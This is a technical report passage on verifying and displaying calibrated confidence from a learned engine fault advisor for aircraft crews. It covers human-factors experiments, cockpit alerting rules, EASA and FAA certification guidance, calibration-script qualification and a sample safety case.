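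Some software will combine the advisor's output with another detector's. If the software treats their errors as independent but both detectors rely on the same position sensor, the combined confidence will be too high, as with the landing system's filter.

If a stuck valve comes free, a diagnosis that was right when the software computed it can be wrong when the crew reads it two seconds later. The delay is longer for ground controllers because the spacecraft's signal takes time to reach them.

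### Repeating the test at the display

Engineers therefore have to repeat the calibration test on what appears on the screen. For the fault advisor, they could:

1. Freeze the display software together with the learned component.
2. Replay the test firings through both at normal speed, with the other alarms active.
3. Record everything the screen shows and when, including blank periods.
4. Take one reading from each firing by a rule fixed in advance, such as the message on the screen three seconds after the advisor's first one appears.
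5. Compare each reading with the true fault at that moment, and count the errors separately for each message the screen can show.

The rule in step 4 affects the result, because a percentage may climb from 60% to 95% as evidence accumulates. The rule should pick the moment when a crew would normally act.

The sample requirement of 1,250 diagnoses at 95% now applies to diagnoses that reach the screen. If the software hides 60% of all diagnoses, the supplier needs 3,125 in total. Engineers can reuse the firings from the component test if nobody has adjusted the display based on those results. A later change to the conventional alarms also calls for a retest, even if the advisor stays the same, because it changes which diagnoses the crew sees.

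### Experiments with displayed confidence

In the most relevant experiment with pilots, McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice in flight. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence, updated continually. The display showed the current confidence and its recent history, according to slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association.

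Pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls than pilots who saw a single overall figure, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which is valuable because a stall caused by ice on the tail calls for roughly the opposite control movements from one caused by ice on the wings. The result is good evidence for showing confidence case by case, but weaker evidence about calibration, because McGuirl and Sarter did not compare updated confidence with miscalibrated confidence.

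Calibrated confidence can still lead people into errors. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) describes an experiment in which 41 students looked for targets in simulated radar images that appeared for one second. An aid then gave a confidence of 25%, 50% or 75%, which matched how often a target was present. With clear images, students reported a target in about 8, 13 and 18 of every 24 trials at the three confidence levels, compared with true numbers of 6, 12 and 18. But the chance of reporting a target in an empty image rose from 26% at the lowest confidence to 63% at the highest.

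Spain and Bliss treat these false alarms as a drawback of displaying confidence. Some of the increase in the false alarm rate is sensible, because few images are empty when the aid shows 75%. The published rates imply that the number of false alarms falls, from about 4.7 per 24 trials at 25% confidence to 3.8 at 75%. A study of reliance therefore needs to report both the rate and the number.

The students' beliefs about the aid also mattered. With blurred images and 75% confidence, those who had read that the aid was an advanced "expert" system reported about 20 targets, while those who had read that it was obsolete reported 18. The difference was borderline significant, but it suggests that training material can change how a crew responds to the same confidence value.

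In the experiment by Li and colleagues, few volunteers noticed the AI's miscalibration, but it made the advice less useful. The 126 volunteers identified cities from photographs, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answers. The AI was always 70% accurate, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Advice raised volunteers' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when confidence matched accuracy, by 7.2 when the AI was overconfident and by 6.5 when it was underconfident.

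In a second experiment, the researchers gave another 126 volunteers feedback and told them about any miscalibration. About three quarters recognised it, but they also trusted the AI's answers less and rejected more of its good advice, so their results did not improve. A note in the manual that the advisor "tends to be overconfident" is therefore a poor substitute for correcting the advisor's confidence.

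People can learn to correct for a miscalibrated display if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), Li and Steyvers had 200 participants use only an AI's displayed confidence to judge whether it was right. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten of 50 trials to 87% in the last ten. Results with an underconfident AI were similar. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant a probable error, 44% of participants failed to learn it.

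Participants had much easier conditions than a crew would. They learned the right answer immediately after every trial, and the AI was wrong half the time, so they saw many errors. A fleet with 20 confirmed faults a year would take two and a half years to provide such feedback 50 times, and it would be spread over many crews.

### Choosing a format

| Display | What a test can verify | Demands on the crew |
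|---|---|---|
| "Valve fault, 95%" | The error rate at each displayed value | Compare the number with a threshold for acting |
| "Valve fault, high confidence" | One error rate per category, for a stated mix of cases | Quick to read, but the crew must know what "high" means |
| "Closing time 410–490 ms" | Coverage, width and misses on each side | Compare the interval with the valve's limit |
| "Valve or sensor" | How often the list contains the true fault | Decide between the candidates |
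| No diagnosis | How often faults occur while the display is blank, and the accuracy of what remains | Use the normal procedures |

A percentage gives the most information, but people interpret it differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. On an engine display, "VALVE 80%" could look like a valve position. Crews can learn the right reading in training, but the label should also make clear what the number refers to.

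In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that confidence displays only slightly affected how people rated an answer, and that these effects disappeared once people learned whether it was correct. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, found that displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence increased appropriate switching by 12%. For the fault advisor, a line such as "current high, position unchanged" would give the crew something to check, if they have time to read it.

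Words are no clearer than percentages, because people interpret them differently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects earlier studies of this. In one, people took "likely" to mean 72% on average. In another, the middle half of the answers ranged from 55% to 85%. If the threshold for shutting down an engine is 80%, some pilots would act on "likely" and others would wait. A category works better if the crew learns how often it was right in testing (such as 19 times in 20 for "high") or if each category has its own procedure.

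Evidence on lists of candidates is mixed. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label images with one of four displays: no advice, the model's top answer with its confidence, its top ten answers with theirs, or a conformal list with 95% coverage. On ordinary images, people did no better with conformal lists than with the other kinds of advice, and sometimes did worse. Conformal lists had an advantage on distorted images, where the model was less accurate and its confidence less reliable.

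The advantage was clearest with short lists. Long lists can take more effort to use, and they also occurred on ordinary images, where about one list in 20 had more than 60 labels.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a clearer benefit. With 50 people per treatment, those given conformal lists were more accurate on all three tasks than those given fixed-length lists, although both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often. Unlike with a fixed-length list, people can judge how uncertain the model is from the length of a conformal list. Zhang and colleagues' top-ten display also gave percentages, which may partly explain the different results.

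People may like lists for reasons unrelated to performance. Participants in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022) trusted the model more and found it more useful when it gave lists instead of single answers, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Each group had just 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Pilots' preferences are therefore weak evidence that a list will help them.

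*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that the best way to use a list is not well defined, even in theory. Whatever strategy crews adopt, the software should let them choose a fault that isn't on the list. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites work showing that people may do worse if they have to pick from the list.

A blank display is sensible when a run-time monitor rejects the input, but the crew must be able to tell "advisor unavailable" from "no fault found". For an engine burn, when the crew has seconds to decide, two or three fixed messages are probably best, each with its own procedure and tested error rate. Percentages, evidence and short lists become more useful when the crew has minutes to decide.

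### Cockpit rules

Two airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes limit these choices. EASA's CS 25.1302 covers equipment that the flight crew uses from its normal seats. The matching US rule, § 25.1302, requires the applicant to show that such systems, individually and in combination, suit qualified crews. The US Federal Aviation Administration explained in *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) that the rule is meant to minimise crew errors and help crews detect and manage those that still occur.

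For the fault advisor, "in combination" includes showing "valve fault, 60%" while a conventional alarm indicates a sensor fault. The applicant would have to show that crews can handle the disagreement. EASA covers the calibration of the 60% separately, in its objectives for learned components.

EASA's CS 25.1322 requires alerts to be red for warnings, amber or yellow for cautions, and any colour except red or green for advisories. Designers must also limit other uses of red, amber and yellow. The confidence bar that Spain and Bliss used was red at 75%, orange at 50% and yellow at 25%, so in a cockpit it could make an advisory look like a warning. A traffic-light scheme with green for high confidence would cause similar problems.

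An alert's level depends on how urgently the crew must respond, not on how probable the fault is. A possible engine fire may justify a warning at 20% confidence, while a failed lamp remains an advisory at 99%. Designers therefore have to keep confidence visually separate from urgency. According to U.S. Department of Transportation guidance (2013), warnings and cautions also need attention-getting cues through at least two senses, such as a light and a tone. If the advisor triggered a new caution whenever its confidence crossed a threshold, the tone could sound repeatedly as the confidence fluctuated. The department notes that the number of alerts can be unacceptable even when each one follows a consistent design.

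### Calibration and the operator's own judgement

Pilots combine the displayed confidence with their own observations, and calibration does not guarantee that the two are compatible. In the following 200 cases, the pilot forms a view before looking at the advisor.

| Advisor shows valve fault at | Pilot's own view | Cases | Valve faults | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Doubtful | 50 | 30 | 60% |
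| 60% | Convinced | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 80% | Doubtful | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| 80% | Convinced | 75 | 70 | 93% |

The advisor is perfectly calibrated, because 60 of the 100 cases at 60% and 80 of the 100 at 80% are valve faults. The pilot's judgement is informative too, since faults are more common when the pilot is convinced. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, a doubtful pilot should act when the advisor shows 60% but not when it shows 80%. This pattern could arise if the advisor's 80% diagnoses often come from a faulty sensor and the pilot can see a separate gauge that reveals the problem.

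Few pilots would discover such a rule. Acting in all 200 cases gives 60 wrong decisions, and a pilot who trusts higher percentages more cannot do better. Not acting in the 25 cases where a doubtful pilot sees 80% reduces the number to 55.

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that there are infinitely many situations like this. Their remedy is human-alignment, which requires that the probability of a fault never falls when neither the advisor's nor the operator's confidence falls. If this holds, the best policy can be to trust higher percentages more.

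Calibrating the advisor separately for each level of the operator's own confidence is enough to achieve alignment. In the example, the advisor would show the doubtful pilot 40% instead of 80%. But the software would first have to ask for the pilot's view, and there is rarely time for that in an emergency. A more practical option is to ask pilots for their view in the simulator and check whether the advisor's calibration differs between doubtful and convinced pilots.

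The same researchers tested the idea in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) with 703 participants. Each participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design, and the researchers confirmed that its calibration error stayed low after they rounded the numbers for display. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards participants saw.

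Among participants whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. Adjusting the AI's confidence to participants' own confidence improved results in the worst-aligned group by only about two points. The larger difference is hard to attribute to alignment alone, because biasing the cards also changed how often they misled people, and comparing participants by their first guess only partly corrects for this.

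Alignment also affects how quickly people could learn when to trust an advisor. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove that, in the worst case, the total loss from imperfect decisions while learning grows at least in proportion to

√(operator's confidence levels × displayed confidence levels × decisions)

Replacing 101 whole percentages with three levels reduces this by a factor of 5.8. If alignment is perfect, the number of displayed levels may not matter. These results describe ideal learners, but they are another reason to prefer a display with a few fixed levels unless engineers have checked alignment.

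### Deliberately distorted confidence

If people don't use calibrated numbers well, designers could change the numbers to get better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this with questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm and income. They used data from earlier participants to model how people respond to advice, then chose the distortion that the model predicted would work best. This distortion made the advice look more confident without changing the recommended answer.

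Each of the 50 people recruited per task saw either the original or the distorted confidence. The distortion improved final accuracy on nearly all tasks. In a repeat with British participants on two tasks, accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with distorted confidence. The gain was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

The likely reason is that people used the advice too little. It was right 78 to 90% of the time, while participants in the earlier data were right 64 to 73% of the time on their own, yet they changed their response in only about half of the cases. Almost anything that pushed them towards the advice would have helped. An experienced flight engineer may know more than the advisor about some faults, and pushing the engineer towards the advice could then do harm. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that overconfidence reduced the benefit of advice for volunteers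 whose AI was 70% accurate.

Vodrahalli and colleagues say that the distortion can mislead users and that their methods are not suitable for practical use. They did not test experts or allow for people adapting over time. Li and Steyvers' participants did adapt, so crews might learn to discount an exaggerated number. Engineers would then have to exaggerate it further. A distortion fitted to the average user would also mislead a pilot who takes the number at face value and compares it with a threshold.

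Distorting the displayed confidence to influence crews also removes the basis for verifying it. Engineers can test an 85% confidence level by counting how often outputs with that score are correct, but a number chosen for its effect on behaviour has no such frequency to match. The project would instead have to show that the number improves decisions for every type of crew and fault, and repeat the test as crews gain experience. If crews underuse a calibrated display, better training, clearer evidence or a fixed procedure would address the problem without making the number false.

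Miscalibrated confidence may still have a place in training. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, practised with a 94% accurate AI, and then worked without it. One group saw the AI's original, underconfident probabilities, another saw calibrated ones, and a third saw only its answers. Accuracy rose by about three points in each group, but only the group shown underconfident probabilities became better calibrated, with its mean squared calibration error falling from 0.063 to 0.041. Because the aim was to improve unaided judgement, the result doesn't support using underconfident displays in flight. Trainees would also need practice with the real display afterwards, or they might misread its numbers.

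### Testing the display with operators

A calibrated display can still fail in use, so the last test must include operators. The U.S. Department of Transportation says applicants may evaluate an alerting function in a laboratory, in a simulator or in flight. A simulator is the practical choice for the fault advisor because the test has to include wrong diagnoses during engine start, steady burn and shutdown.

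Each crew should handle comparable faults without the advisor, with the diagnosis alone and with the diagnosis plus confidence, in an order that varies between crews. In some runs, the tester should ask for the crew's own diagnosis before the advisor's appears. The main measures are:

- how often crews accept right and wrong diagnoses at each displayed level
- how often they end up with the right answer, given whether their first one was right or wrong
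- the time they take to decide, and how many unnecessary checks they make
- their workload, including on tasks unrelated to the fault
- how often they believe that diagnoses at each level are right, compared with the true figure.

It is difficult to test how crews respond to wrong diagnoses shown at 95% confidence, because these should be rare. In a session of 28 diagnoses, a calibrated advisor would make only one or two such errors. If testers add more, crews will learn that diagnoses shown at 95% are right less often than that. It is better to keep the mix of right and wrong diagnoses realistic and stage one wrong diagnosis late in each session, at a point that varies between crews.

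Recent studies with professional pilots have been small. Zhang et al. (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, had 32 pilots compare two kinds of AI support for diverting a flight. In autumn 2025, 21 commercial pilots tried a digital assistant in a cockpit simulator, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. If 30 crews each faced one staged error and all caught it, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that crews miss fewer than about 10% of such errors. Small operator tests can therefore reveal serious problems but not verify a low rate of human error.

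Average accuracy can hide the most dangerous failure, which is crews accepting a wrong diagnosis. Suppose crews are right 80% of the time without the advisor. When it shows a diagnosis with 95% confidence, they are right 97% of the time if the diagnosis is correct but only 35% of the time if it is wrong. If that confidence is calibrated, their overall accuracy rises to 94%, even though they fail to catch nearly two thirds of the advisor's mistakes. The project has to decide beforehand whether that is acceptable for each fault, as it did for the advisor's own errors.

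If crews accept diagnoses equally often at 60% and 95% confidence, the number isn't influencing them. If they decide correctly but only after the engine burn has ended, the display takes too long to use. Changing the format or the training may fix either problem, but a new format can also change which diagnoses reach the screen. If it does, engineers need to repeat the calibration test at the display before they bring in another group of crews.

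## Fitting calibration evidence into avionics approval

An aviation authority has to accept the evidence that the fault advisor is safe before an airliner can carry it. Authorities judge most avionics software by how engineers developed it. Calibration evidence is a count of right and wrong answers, which has no obvious place in that kind of review.

### How conventional approval works

ARP4754B, a guideline from the standards body SAE International, covers the development of aircraft and their systems. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out what would happen if each one failed or gave misleading information, and classify the worst effect. This classification normally sets the development assurance level, from E to A, which determines how rigorous development has to be. Engineers then break the aircraft's requirements down into requirements for each system and each item of hardware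 and software.

Avionics developers follow DO-178C for software, a standard published by the US aviation standards body RTCA. They refine the requirements until they are detailed enough to code from, then link each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so an assessor can find out why any line of code is there. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. If the tests never run part of the code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the product.

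| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | Every condition, shown to affect its decision independently |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No figure required | No structural coverage required |
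| E | No safety effect | None | DO-178C sets no objectives |

The limits in the third column apply to failures of the whole system. A DO-178C software level describes only how thoroughly the developers worked, so "Level C" does not imply that a program fails less than once in 100,000 hours.

An advisory display does not automatically get a low assurance level. In 1989, one engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 failed and the crew shut down the other. The aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England, and 47 people died. If a display could lead a crew into the same mistake, the safety assessment has to classify its wrong answers by the severity of that outcome.

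### Where a trained model fits badly

Training sets all the weights in the advisor's network together, so engineers can trace requirements to the model as a whole but not to individual weights. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that requirements flow-down may not fully describe the behaviour of a learned system.

Structural coverage is easy to achieve but provides little evidence that a network's outputs are correct. The code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, so a single test case can execute nearly every statement even if the advisor's answer is wrong. Coverage also doesn't reveal a wrong value in the correction. If a programmer typed a temperature of 12.2 instead of 1.22, a confidence of 95.3% would become 56.1% instead of 92.1%, but the coverage would be identical.

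Conventional testing would catch that typing error, because a requirement can state the correct temperature and a test can compare the result with it. The work could therefore be divided between conventional methods, which can verify that the flight software calculates the same numbers as the model engineers tested, and statistical tests, which can verify that those numbers match the observed accuracy.

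The statistical part still looks odd to an assessor used to DO-178C. A conventional test has one correct result, and engineers have to resolve any failure, but under the sample requirement the advisor can pass with 72 known wrong diagnoses. Engineers should examine each of them. If 30 involve the same type of valve, the advisor has a dangerous weakness even though its total is acceptable. If engineers retrain the advisor to fix this, they need a new test set.

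Retraining also means that all the earlier error counts no longer apply. By contrast, when a conventional program changes, the links between requirements, code and tests help show which tests to repeat.

### From the displayed percentage to the hazard

The safety assessment needs a rate per flight hour, while a calibration test gives an error rate per diagnosis. Suppose an engine malfunctions once in 100,000 flight hours and the advisor then diagnoses the cause. In the example test, 54 of 1,000 diagnoses were wrong but displayed at 95% confidence. The crew would see such a diagnosis about 5.4 times in 10 million flight hours. If the 95% label were accurate, they would see one 3 times in the same period.

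Both figures are well within the limit for a major effect but exceed the limit of once in 10 million hours for a hazardous one. A perfectly calibrated advisor can therefore be too unreliable for its purpose. To meet the hazardous limit, no more than 1% of all diagnoses could be both wrong and displayed with 95% confidence.

An applicant would find it hard to defend reducing these figures by the share of mistakes that crews catch. EASA's *Concept Paper Issue 02* (2024), summarising existing guidance on flight crew error, describes the probabilities of error as impossible to predict. Simulator results can support the design of the display, but they are a weak basis for a multiplier in a safety calculation.

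False diagnoses on healthy engines are a bigger problem. If the advisor makes one every 100,000 hours, at least half of its diagnoses in service will be wrong. A test that includes only faulty engines would not reveal this. Even if the advisor never misdiagnosed a real fault, the 95% label would be accurate only if it made a false diagnosis on a healthy engine no more than once in 1.9 million hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 5.7 million hours on healthy engines without a false diagnosis.

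Designers can avoid much of this by letting the advisor run only after a conventional alarm has identified the affected engine. The advisor then only names the faulty part, and the relevant population is all alarms, including false ones. It no longer influences which engine the crew considers shutting down, so its mistakes may also be less severe.

### What EASA asks of a confidence output

EASA's concept paper is its most detailed finalized guidance on learned components. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that teams with them (Level 2). The fault advisor is probably Level 1B, which covers systems that support a person's decision, such as the paper's example of an assistant that suggests where to divert a flight. At this level, EASA expects the system to give the user explanations and to meet the existing cockpit design rules.

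Several objectives deal with confidence and the operational design domain (ODD):

| Objective | What the applicant should provide | What it could mean for the fault advisor |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output, from measurements or quantified uncertainty | The displayed percentage |
| EXP-05 | Monitoring of whether inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution | Checks on each sensor reading and on trends across flights |
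| EXP-06 | Monitoring of whether outputs are within the specified performance limits | Rejection of physically impossible valve timings |
| EXP-07 | Monitoring of whether output confidence is within its specified level | No diagnosis shown below a minimum confidence |
| EXP-08 | Recording of the three monitors' results | A log that engineers can compare with inspections |
| EXP-18 | Training and procedures for handling the monitors' outputs | A checklist for low confidence and for "advisor unavailable" |
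| EXP-19 | Timely information about unsafe operating conditions | A message before the crew relies on a bad diagnosis |

The sections containing these objectives set no numerical threshold for calibration, and EXP-04 does not mention calibration. An applicant could argue that a raw softmax output "quantifies" uncertainty, even if that output is badly overconfident.

The concept paper's guidance on surrogate models, which are fast substitutes for slow physics simulations, calls calibration an important element of uncertainty quantification. But it defines a calibrated model circularly, as one that "produces calibrated probabilities", and the definition's footnote cites a technology company's blog. An applicant therefore has to propose the definition, the measure and the limit, and persuade the authority to accept them.

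Calibration matters more to the monitoring objectives than their wording suggests, because a monitor of output confidence can work as designed and still let through more errors than its specification implies. Suppose the advisor hides every diagnosis below 80% confidence. In the example test, that would leave 900 diagnoses. Their displayed confidences imply 90 errors, but the actual number is 120, a third more.

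EXP-05 calls for two kinds of check. Software can immediately check whether one oil temperature is within the permitted range, but it needs many readings to establish that the distribution has changed. An aircraft might stay within every limit on every flight even as its route network moves from cool airports to hot ones. The range check belongs on board, while engineers on the ground could run the distribution check on fleet data.

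For EXP-18, a project could write one procedure for each message the display can show. At 95% confidence, the crew might follow the checklist for the named fault, at 80% first check the diagnosis against one independent reading, and at 60% use the general engine checklist. The authority can then use the error rate measured at each level to estimate how often each procedure will start from a wrong diagnosis.

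EXP-19 is harder to satisfy because the information has to arrive in time for the crew to act. If a monitor takes ten seconds to detect a sensor problem and the advisor displays its diagnosis after three, the crew may have acted on the diagnosis before the warning appears. The project should measure the delay between the diagnosis and the warning, and hold back the diagnosis until the monitor has finished if the crew has time to wait.

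#### When something changes

EASA also sets out which objectives apply again when an applicant reuses an approved learned component. It covers four cases: a new installation, a new application, new development tools and a new computing platform. EXP-04 to EXP-09 apply in all four, so an applicant who changes the processor has to address confidence and monitoring again, even if the trained model stays the same.

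There is a technical reason to agree. Suppose the new processor rounds the network's logits to the nearest quarter. A logit of 2.9 gives 94.8% confidence, but the rounded value of 3.0 gives 95.3%. If the display's top level starts at 95%, rounding moves the diagnosis up a level without changing the named fault. A test that compared only the named faults would miss this.

For a new installation, such as the same advisor on another engine type, EASA also expects the applicant to reassess the ODD boundaries, the data and the verification of the trained model. For a new processor, EASA allows credit for most of the earlier work on data and training, so the applicant can focus on showing that the new processor gives the same displayed confidence for every case in an existing test set. The test set can still be used afterwards, provided nobody changes the model in response to the comparison.

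The recording objectives cover part of what engineers need to check calibration in service. Under EXP-09, the applicant should provide the means to record and retrieve operational data, with enough information to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and follow trends over time. These data do not include the true fault, so the airline still has to link each recorded diagnosis to an inspection result, including diagnoses that the crew ignored.

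### Rules and standards in progress

Issue 02 is guidance, and EASA states that following it does not guarantee approval. Until formal rules exist, EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how a project will handle a novel feature. The applicant should agree on the calibration criterion with EASA at that stage, before anyone has seen the results.

EASA is developing binding requirements. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, divides the work into a general framework, guidance on complying with it, and changes to the rules for individual domains such as airworthiness. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and accepted comments until 10 March 2026. EASA says the proposal's detailed specifications respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence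 Act.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of September 2026, EASA had not yet published its responses to those comments or its planned second proposal, which would apply the framework to individual domains. The applicant for a cockpit advisor therefore knows the general direction of the airworthiness rules but not their final text. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade press article, reports that the first proposal initially limits how critical AI systems may be and rules out continuous learning in safety-related ones. The ban on continuous learning suits calibration testing, because a component that kept learning would soon differ from the one engineers tested.

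The underlying EU law has also been changing. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to both the Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation nine days after EASA opened its consultation. In June 2026, the EU Council gave final approval to streamlining certain AI rules, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Applicants still have reason to measure calibration, but references to particular legal requirements may need updating.

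EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a person may be remote or absent. Issue 02 remains more relevant to the fault advisor, which learns from labelled examples and leaves decisions to the crew. EASA also based its rulemaking on Issue 02.

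A joint group from SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE is writing an industry process standard (SAE ARP6983, EUROCAE ED-324) for aviation products that use machine learning. The group had not finished it when EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024, and EASA planned to use such standards to complete its guidance. An applicant has to agree with the authority on whether a published standard applies, and in which edition, because publication alone does not make it an accepted way to comply.

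The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from systems that continue to learn in operation. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting where the safety risk is lower, and relying on industry standards where possible. For an individual project, the FAA can record the agreed approach to a novel feature in an issue paper, much as EASA does in a Certification Review Item. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA as a member of the group that helped develop EASA's first proposal.

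The UK Civil Aviation Authority can impose a special condition, an extra requirement for a product with a novel feature that existing airworthiness rules do not adequately cover. For the fault advisor, this could require the applicant to establish the error rate at each displayed confidence level and state the conditions in which those rates hold. An applicant seeking approval from several authorities should ask early whether one test can satisfy all of them. Otherwise, the applicant may have to collect a second set of independent cases because one authority defines a correct diagnosis slightly differently.

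### DIN SPEC 92005

In 2024, the German standards institute DIN published DIN SPEC 92005, on uncertainty quantification in machine learning. It provides common terms and recommendations that apply to any industry. A DIN SPEC comes from a temporary working group and does not require the broad consensus needed for a full DIN standard.

A general reference on uncertainty can help an avionics supplier and a manufacturer agree on what their documents mean by the term before they argue about results. Because the reference is not an aviation standard, an applicant who cites it still has to show that the chosen methods suit the hazard. Any numerical limit has to come from the project's own safety assessment.

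### Qualifying the calibration scripts

Engineers will calculate the error counts, confidence bounds and corrections with software, which can have bugs. Under DO-178C, they must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to do this at five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5.

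DO-178C's tool qualification criteria apply fairly well to calibration scripts, although they were not written for them. A script that decides whether the advisor passes could fail to detect an error, which normally puts it at tool qualification level 5 (TQL-5). A script that fits the temperature needs stricter qualification because its output becomes part of the flight software. For Level C software, that would mean TQL-3.

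Independently verifying a tool's outputs can make it unnecessary to qualify the tool. EASA's conference paper proposes that an AI-based tool, too, may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but that it does if people rely on them in a safety-related activity without such a check. The retest after recalibration checks the fitted temperature in this way. It would detect a temperature wrong enough to push the error rates on the sealed test set outside their limits, but not a smaller error.

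The sample requirement is practical for the pass/fail script because it depends on a count, so a second engineer can repeat the calculation with separately written code. Both engineers should read the original records, since any mistakes in a shared file of "cleaned" results would affect both calculations. A requirement based on a kernel estimator or a sweep over bins would be much harder to check independently.

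If the project does qualify the script at TQL-5, it has to write down what the script must do, test it against those requirements in the environment where engineers will use it, and control its version. The tests could include:

- the example table of 1,000 advisories, for which the script must return an ECE of 0.035
- two files of 1,250 diagnoses, one with 72 errors, which must pass, and one with 73, which must fail
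- a file in which two diagnoses come from the same engine run, which the script must reject
- a file with missing outputs, which must stop the calculation
- 1,000 simulated tests of an advisor with a true error rate of 5%, of which about 900 should pass, and 1,000 with a rate of 7%, of which no more than about 50 should pass.

Missing outputs deserve their own test because data-analysis software often drops incomplete records without warning. Suppose the advisor makes 85 errors in 1,250 cases, and in 15 of those errors the sensor data froze and the record contains no score. If the script drops those 15 records, it reports 70 errors and the advisor passes.

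The simulator that generates test cases is the hardest tool to qualify. It supplies both the sensor signals and the "true" fault, so nothing later in the process can expose its errors. For surrogate models, Issue 02 says the applicant should record the accuracy of the reference model and address the uncertainty the surrogate adds. It leaves the link to DO-330 for a later issue. The same two steps are reasonable for a simulator that supports a calibration claim.

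### A sample evidence package

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, address this kind of assurance for learned components. For the aircraft version of the fault advisor, the part of the safety case that concerns confidence might look like this:

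| Claim | Evidence | Objection an assessor would raise |
|---|---|---|
| The permitted error rate is safe | Hazard analysis, with wrong diagnoses converted to a rate per flight hour | The 7% limit comes from the label, and the hazard may require a stricter one |
| The test cases represent service | ODD regions, alarm records and expected fault frequencies | Records leave out faults that mechanics never confirmed |
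| At least 93% of diagnoses shown at 95% are right | No more than 72 errors in 1,250 independent cases from a sealed set | Most cases are simulated |
| The count is correct | Qualified script or independent recount from the original records | Both counts may use the same wrong labels |
| The aircraft displays what engineers tested | Sealed test run on the flight processor through the display software | A later software update could change the result |
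| The advisor gives no diagnosis outside its ODD | Tests just beyond each boundary and with failed sensors | The monitor also changes which diagnoses remain |
| Crews respond appropriately | Procedures for every message and simulator sessions with staged errors | Thirty crews cannot demonstrate a low rate of human error |
| The result stays valid in service | Recorded diagnoses, inspection results and a rule for withdrawing the advisor | Faults are too rare to reveal a gradual decline |

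The first objection can invalidate the whole package. Suppose the hazard analysis allows at most 1% of diagnoses to be both wrong and displayed with 95% confidence. If an advisor displays 60% of its diagnoses at that level, no more than 1.7% of those can be wrong. An advisor that meets this limit is underconfident at 95%, so it should show a higher number or a category with its own tested error rate. The project should decide what to display before it writes the calibration requirement, because the required number of cases depends on that decision.

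Tests on real engines only partly answer the objection about simulated cases. Suppose the manufacturer introduces 40 faults on a test stand and the advisor reports 95% confidence in its diagnosis of 24 of them. Even if all 24 diagnoses are right, engineers can conclude, at the 95% confidence level, only that the real error rate is below 12%. They will learn more by reproducing each of the 40 faults in the simulator and comparing the network's raw scores for the real and simulated versions. If real faults consistently produce lower scores, a few dozen pairs may be enough to show it, long before enough wrong diagnoses accumulate to reveal the problem. If the scores agree, that would support the simulator for those 40 faults but would not show whether it is accurate for others.

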